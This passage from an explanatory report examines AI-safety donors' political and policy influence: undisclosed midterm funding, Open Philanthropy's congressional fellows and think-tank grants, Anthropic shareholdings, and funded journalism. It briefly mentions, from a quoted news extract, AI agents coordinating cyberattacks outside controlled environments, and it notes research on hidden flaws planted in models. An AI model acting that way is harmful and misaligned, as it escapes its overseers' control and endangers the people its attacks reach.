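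Transformer found this ironic for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. It also compared Public First unfavourably with Leading the Future, whose super PAC names all its donors. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its own donors, but the nonprofit isn't its main way of influencing elections.

Public First Action declined, as a general policy, to discuss its donors. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, instead said the group was working to amplify public demand for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to the super PACs, offered the fullest defence, saying that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard".

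Cohen is correct about the practice. Legum (2026), in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, counted that much from nonprofits with secret donors in the 2026 midterms, more than six times the figure for 2018, and Public First's share is small. But common practice is a poor defence for a group that asks AI companies to disclose more than the law requires. Donors may have honest reasons for staying anonymous, such as working for a company whose leaders back the other side. Public First Action could have given that reason, which would have been better than giving none.

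The hidden share grew after Transformer's article. By the end of June the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of the total by then, so other donors had given more than $60 million.

Part of that money evidently went into elections. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a tracker run by the writer Molly White, shows that the Democratic super PAC raised $2.9 million and spent $16 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the network's bipartisan super PAC gave the Democratic one another $3.3 million in the spring. That leaves almost $10 million of the spending unexplained, and the nonprofit is the obvious source.

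No public evidence shows that Moskovitz, Tuna or Coefficient Giving paid for any of this, though Moskovitz's wealth, interest in AI safety and early investment in Anthropic make him a plausible donor. None of them is among the tracker's named donors. The largest individual gifts it lists are $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and almost as much from Peter Lofgren, a member of the company's technical staff. But the list has gaps, and its latest gift dates from June. Donors could also have given to the nonprofit without being publicly identified, so the absence of Moskovitz's name is weak evidence that he didn't contribute.

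Some of Coefficient Giving's employees have given directly to candidates who favour AI regulation, including Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Each person can give a candidate at most $3,500 per election. These private donations don't show that the organisation or its funders took part. Anthropic's employees gave much more this way, over $880,000 by the end of March. Transformer discloses in the same article that Coefficient Giving is its main donor. This makes its criticism of Public First more credible, because it criticised people on its own funder's side of the argument.

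Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a hostile report from an advocacy group, presents Coefficient Giving's $3.9 billion in grants and $135 million in political money as parts of one machine with Moskovitz at its centre. Treating the two sums as one budget hides the rules that separate them. A private foundation can't legally pay for a candidate's campaign, and Moskovitz's recorded gifts to Future Forward were personal donations.

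Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes a more serious objection, that a handful of people with money in AI are drowning out everyone else on how to regulate it. It counts over $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to allied political groups before the midterms, and puts Anthropic in the same category as OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz. Public First's supporters can answer that Anthropic is asking for rules that would bind Anthropic itself. That is a real difference, but a company may still prefer rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can, and critics have suggested that Anthropic is doing this.

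### What the money bought

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Estimates of what Public First's side spent supporting him range from $13 million to $15 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for Leading the Future's views.

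By then the safety side had spent nearly $28 million nationwide, against its opponents' $22 million, according to Fortune (2026), which concluded that both were getting very little in return. The networks then became more cautious. A week before the November vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future and had called the affair "so much of a distraction".

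Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, its largest expenditure on a competitive race in November. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its record was mixed, because most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Public hostility to the industry probably helped the cause of regulation more than Public First's advertising did.

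The last campaign reports, filed on 3 December, cover 15 October to 23 November. They revealed many late manoeuvres in the midterms but not all of the donors behind them, according to a Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026). Such reports also can't identify the people who gave to Public First Action.

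## Grants to Washington policy groups and the charges against them

A private foundation can't fund a candidate's campaign, but it can fund people to advise whoever wins. Open Philanthropy funded fellowships that put technical experts into government offices, and think tanks whose researchers testify to Congress and sometimes take government jobs. It was open about wanting influence. Its job advertisement *(Senior) Policy Advisor* described the work as "U.S. AI policy engagement and advocacy" and listed $10–30 million as the amount that advisors who made grants would be expected to direct.

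Schleifer seems to have written little about these grants. The closest is probably the Puck story he mentioned in his forum post. That story was about the political activities of Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy, and it came out before the argument over the fellows began. The main reporting comes from Brendan Bordelon, who covered tech lobbying for Politico, and from the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet.

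Schleifer starts with a rich person and finds out whom they meet, as he did with Moskovitz and Biden, while Bordelon starts with a Senate office and finds out who pays the staff. Readers learn more about what a donor wants from Schleifer's method. But Bordelon's suits this subject better, because someone who works in an office every day for a year has more chances to affect a bill than a donor who meets the president once.

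### The Horizon fellows

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the nonprofit in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows.

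Few people in Congress know much about AI. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets outside nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Horizon selects and trains fellows and helps them find a host, which then directs their work. It now funds them for one or two years, at salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Some fellows stay on after the funding ends. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, hired its fellow full-time.

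Open Philanthropy's part in choosing the fellows is less clear. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, told Bordelon that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even when Horizon's founders were still its consultants. But Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy evidently helped decide whom the first advertisements would attract, even if its staff never picked a fellow.

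Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon didn't direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He also said that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but didn't answer when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from there. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in November 2025, reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant.

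The fellows did work in important offices. Each of the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licenses for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023.

There is much less evidence about what they did there. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Senator Todd Young's said its fellow did little on AI. The Washington Examiner found a profile on Horizon's site crediting a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls". It also noted that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill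 to give American customers priority when buying advanced chips. Banks's office didn't respond when asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

The fellows were close to legislation, but nobody has shown that any of them changed a bill to suit a funder. They weren't a uniform group either. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by late 2025, and some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

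Others exaggerated the story slightly when they repeated it. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, though Horizon listed fellows and their hosts on its website. A better criticism came from David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics. He told Bordelon that using an intermediary suggested an attempt to mask the funders, and he wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon could have provided that without giving up anything it says it values.

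### From Georgetown to the White House

Open Philanthropy gave far more to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It granted $55 million before CSET's launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, which was almost all of CSET's funding. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, then held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022.

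While there, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI, to help write the administration's AI policies. The documents behind the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) include the terms of the arrangement. Matheny used the same 1970 law that Horizon relies on. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month, so taxpayers paid for his time in government. Open Philanthropy had earlier funded CSET, where he and Matheny had worked together.

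The Examiner, quoting Semafor, called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of Biden's limits on selling advanced chips to China. It also noted that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep those limits, and that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, at about the time the two men entered government. These facts are weak evidence that Moskovitz's investment shaped the policy. The limits were already in force when Anthropic sent its letter, and many people wanted them because they worried about China's military. Buchanan said that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

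The Washington Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. That is probably the best description of what happened, but such funding is still a form of power, because a donor who spends $97 million on one think tank gets a large say in which experts are available when an administration needs some.

The best evidence that a grantee's work affected policy comes from RAND, the think tank Matheny went on to lead. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action expected the following week. As chief executive, Matheny had reasons to tell staff that their work mattered, but his claim is more direct than anything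 in the reporting on the fellows.

RAND's handling of a plan for licensing advanced AI also gave the critics' case some support. Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, circulated the plan in April 2023 and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND told Bordelon that the plan wasn't yet final and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on its recommendations.

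### Does the money distract from present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might not manage to address both concerns because its attention to technology is so short that "we get one shot".

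RAND's spokesman answered that analysts "can, and should, discuss catastrophic AI risks at the same time" as other effects of AI. Levine said Open Philanthropy funded many policy groups that "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks".

Open Philanthropy did favour groups that worked on its own subject, however. In a post, *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led its work on AI policy, offered "millions (maybe tens of millions)" to right-of-centre groups, provided that they worked on global catastrophic risks from AI. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers said that staff paid for by effective altruists were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

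The money very likely changed what people in Washington talked about. For the charge to hold, other issues must also have been neglected as a result, and the critics offer little evidence of that. Bordelon's article doesn't identify a bill on bias or privacy that Congress dropped because its members were thinking about extinction, and Congress was failing to pass a general privacy law long before Horizon existed.

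The distinction between distant and present harms has also become less clear. In 2023 Venkatasubramanian called the catastrophic risks "speculative science fiction". By November 2026 The New York Times, in the extract posted by Jacobine, was citing recent episodes of AI agents "coordinating their own cyberattacks outside of controlled environments". Such attacks fall short of extinction but are close to what the fellows' funders had been worrying about.

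### Do the funders gain from it?

Open Philanthropy had many ties to the two leading AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company, Asana. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Levine told Bordelon that the grant was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment", so Open Philanthropy stood to gain influence but no share of the profits. The influence doesn't seem to have lasted, since Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more commercial.

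The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz took part in its first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and served as a non-voting observer on its board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later went to work there. When Bordelon was writing, Muehlhauser was one of the company's four directors, and Matheny had just joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose them. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

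Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, concluded that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz made much the same charge about experts working in the Biden administration, and he named Moskovitz. Levine replied that it was "misguided" to think Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were doing this for money. Moskovitz said that he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he made grants, and that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work".

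He appears to have kept that promise. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so they wouldn't personally profit from selling them. The Washington Examiner put the value at roughly $500 million, and by the time Anthropic listed in November 2026 the shares were worth billions. Levine declined to tell The New York Times which nonprofit holds them. Bass (2026), a hostile critic posting on X, claims that Good Ventures holds the shares, that they are worth more than $7.7 billion, and that they make up most of its portfolio, but nobody has confirmed this.

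Bass also argues that the whole field now depends on Anthropic's success, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He exaggerates when he says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", since by his own account the money comes from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. But the shareholding still creates a real problem. If a charity that funds AI safety owns the shares, Moskovitz and Tuna gain nothing personally, but their grantees' future budgets still depend on Anthropic's share price. A policy group in that position might go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI without being asked to. Coefficient Giving also hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff, and Smith calls it a favourite of the company's executives. Naming the nonprofit that holds the shares would at least let outsiders judge how serious the problem is.

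The critics also have to show that the policies would help these companies. Raji argued that only a few rich firms could cope with a licensing system, which would entrench them. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden those firms and spare smaller ones. Both are probably right about some companies. A start-up that never trains a very large model would escape the rules, while one trying to catch up with OpenAI would face another obstacle. Experts funded by Open Philanthropy were promoting licensing, and Altman had urged Congress to require it. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". The chip controls fit the critics' theory better, since they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

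Moskovitz's statements don't sound like someone protecting an investment. As Anthropic went public, he told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." Others who work on AI safety have been harsher about Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Such criticism counts against the idea that the movement works for one company, although critics like Adler may not depend on Moskovitz's money.

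### Is public worry manufactured?

In November 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, argued that Americans distrust AI because rich donors have paid to frighten them. He called the donors and their grantees the "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI's existential risks. Weiss-Blatt calculated that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into the cause, and named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest.

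Her map is good evidence about who pays for these organisations. She calls the result "top down" rather than a grassroots movement, which is hard to dispute for most of the field's history. But the map is much weaker evidence about why ordinary people worry, because the $1 billion covers studying the risks and trying to reduce them as well as talking about them. In early 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million for technical projects whose results few voters will read, such as testing whether safety training can remove hidden flaws that researchers have deliberately put into a model.

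Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money". The poll alone can't establish that, because the two countries also differ in their politics, press and recent economic growth. He would need to show that American opinion changed after the funding began, and on the subjects it covered.

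The second part looks doubtful. A student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism pointed out to Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses rather than extinction. He is hardly neutral, but if the donors had bought public opinion, the public would probably share more of their fears. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential to accelerate science" but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. Sacks is not neutral either, since he is a venture capitalist who has long argued for leaving the industry alone.

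### Paying for journalists

A narrower version of Sacks's charge concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains reporters and pays their salaries while they work in newsrooms such as NBC News, Bloomberg and the Guardian. Its one-year programme has three months of training and nine months in a newsroom, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety funding, lists $26 million in grants to the center, including $23.1 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

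The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* (November 2025) accused these donors of "paying to insert reporters in major newsrooms" who would amplify their concerns. It reviewed the work of that year's 16 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But it didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may well write about the same things. Its examples included chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use. Most of these are present harms, which Raji accuses the same donors of pushing aside.

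Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said the organization "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that fellows and newsrooms have "complete autonomy from Tarbell". The Examiner reported no case of a donor changing a story. The most awkward story it found was an NBC article by a Tarbell fellow about claims that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell. NBC disclosed the connection to its readers.

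Donors can influence coverage without editing any stories. NBC announced large layoffs a month after taking on its fellow, and a newsroom that is losing staff but gets a free AI reporter will probably publish more about AI than it otherwise would. Donors could also influence coverage through the three months of training, when fellows learn which questions about AI matter. None of this makes the articles wrong, and Transformer's criticism of Public First shows that an outlet can criticize its funder's allies.

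AI companies pay for journalism too. OpenAI recently promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a fellowship programme for local news (Abu-Fadel 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). A week later, Tarbell announced plans to spend the same amount on coverage of AI (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Its first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast presented by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton (Abu-Fadel 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). When Tarbell pays for a reporter through a fellowship, the newsroom decides what they cover. Funding a particular programme with well-known hosts gives Tarbell more say over what the audience gets.
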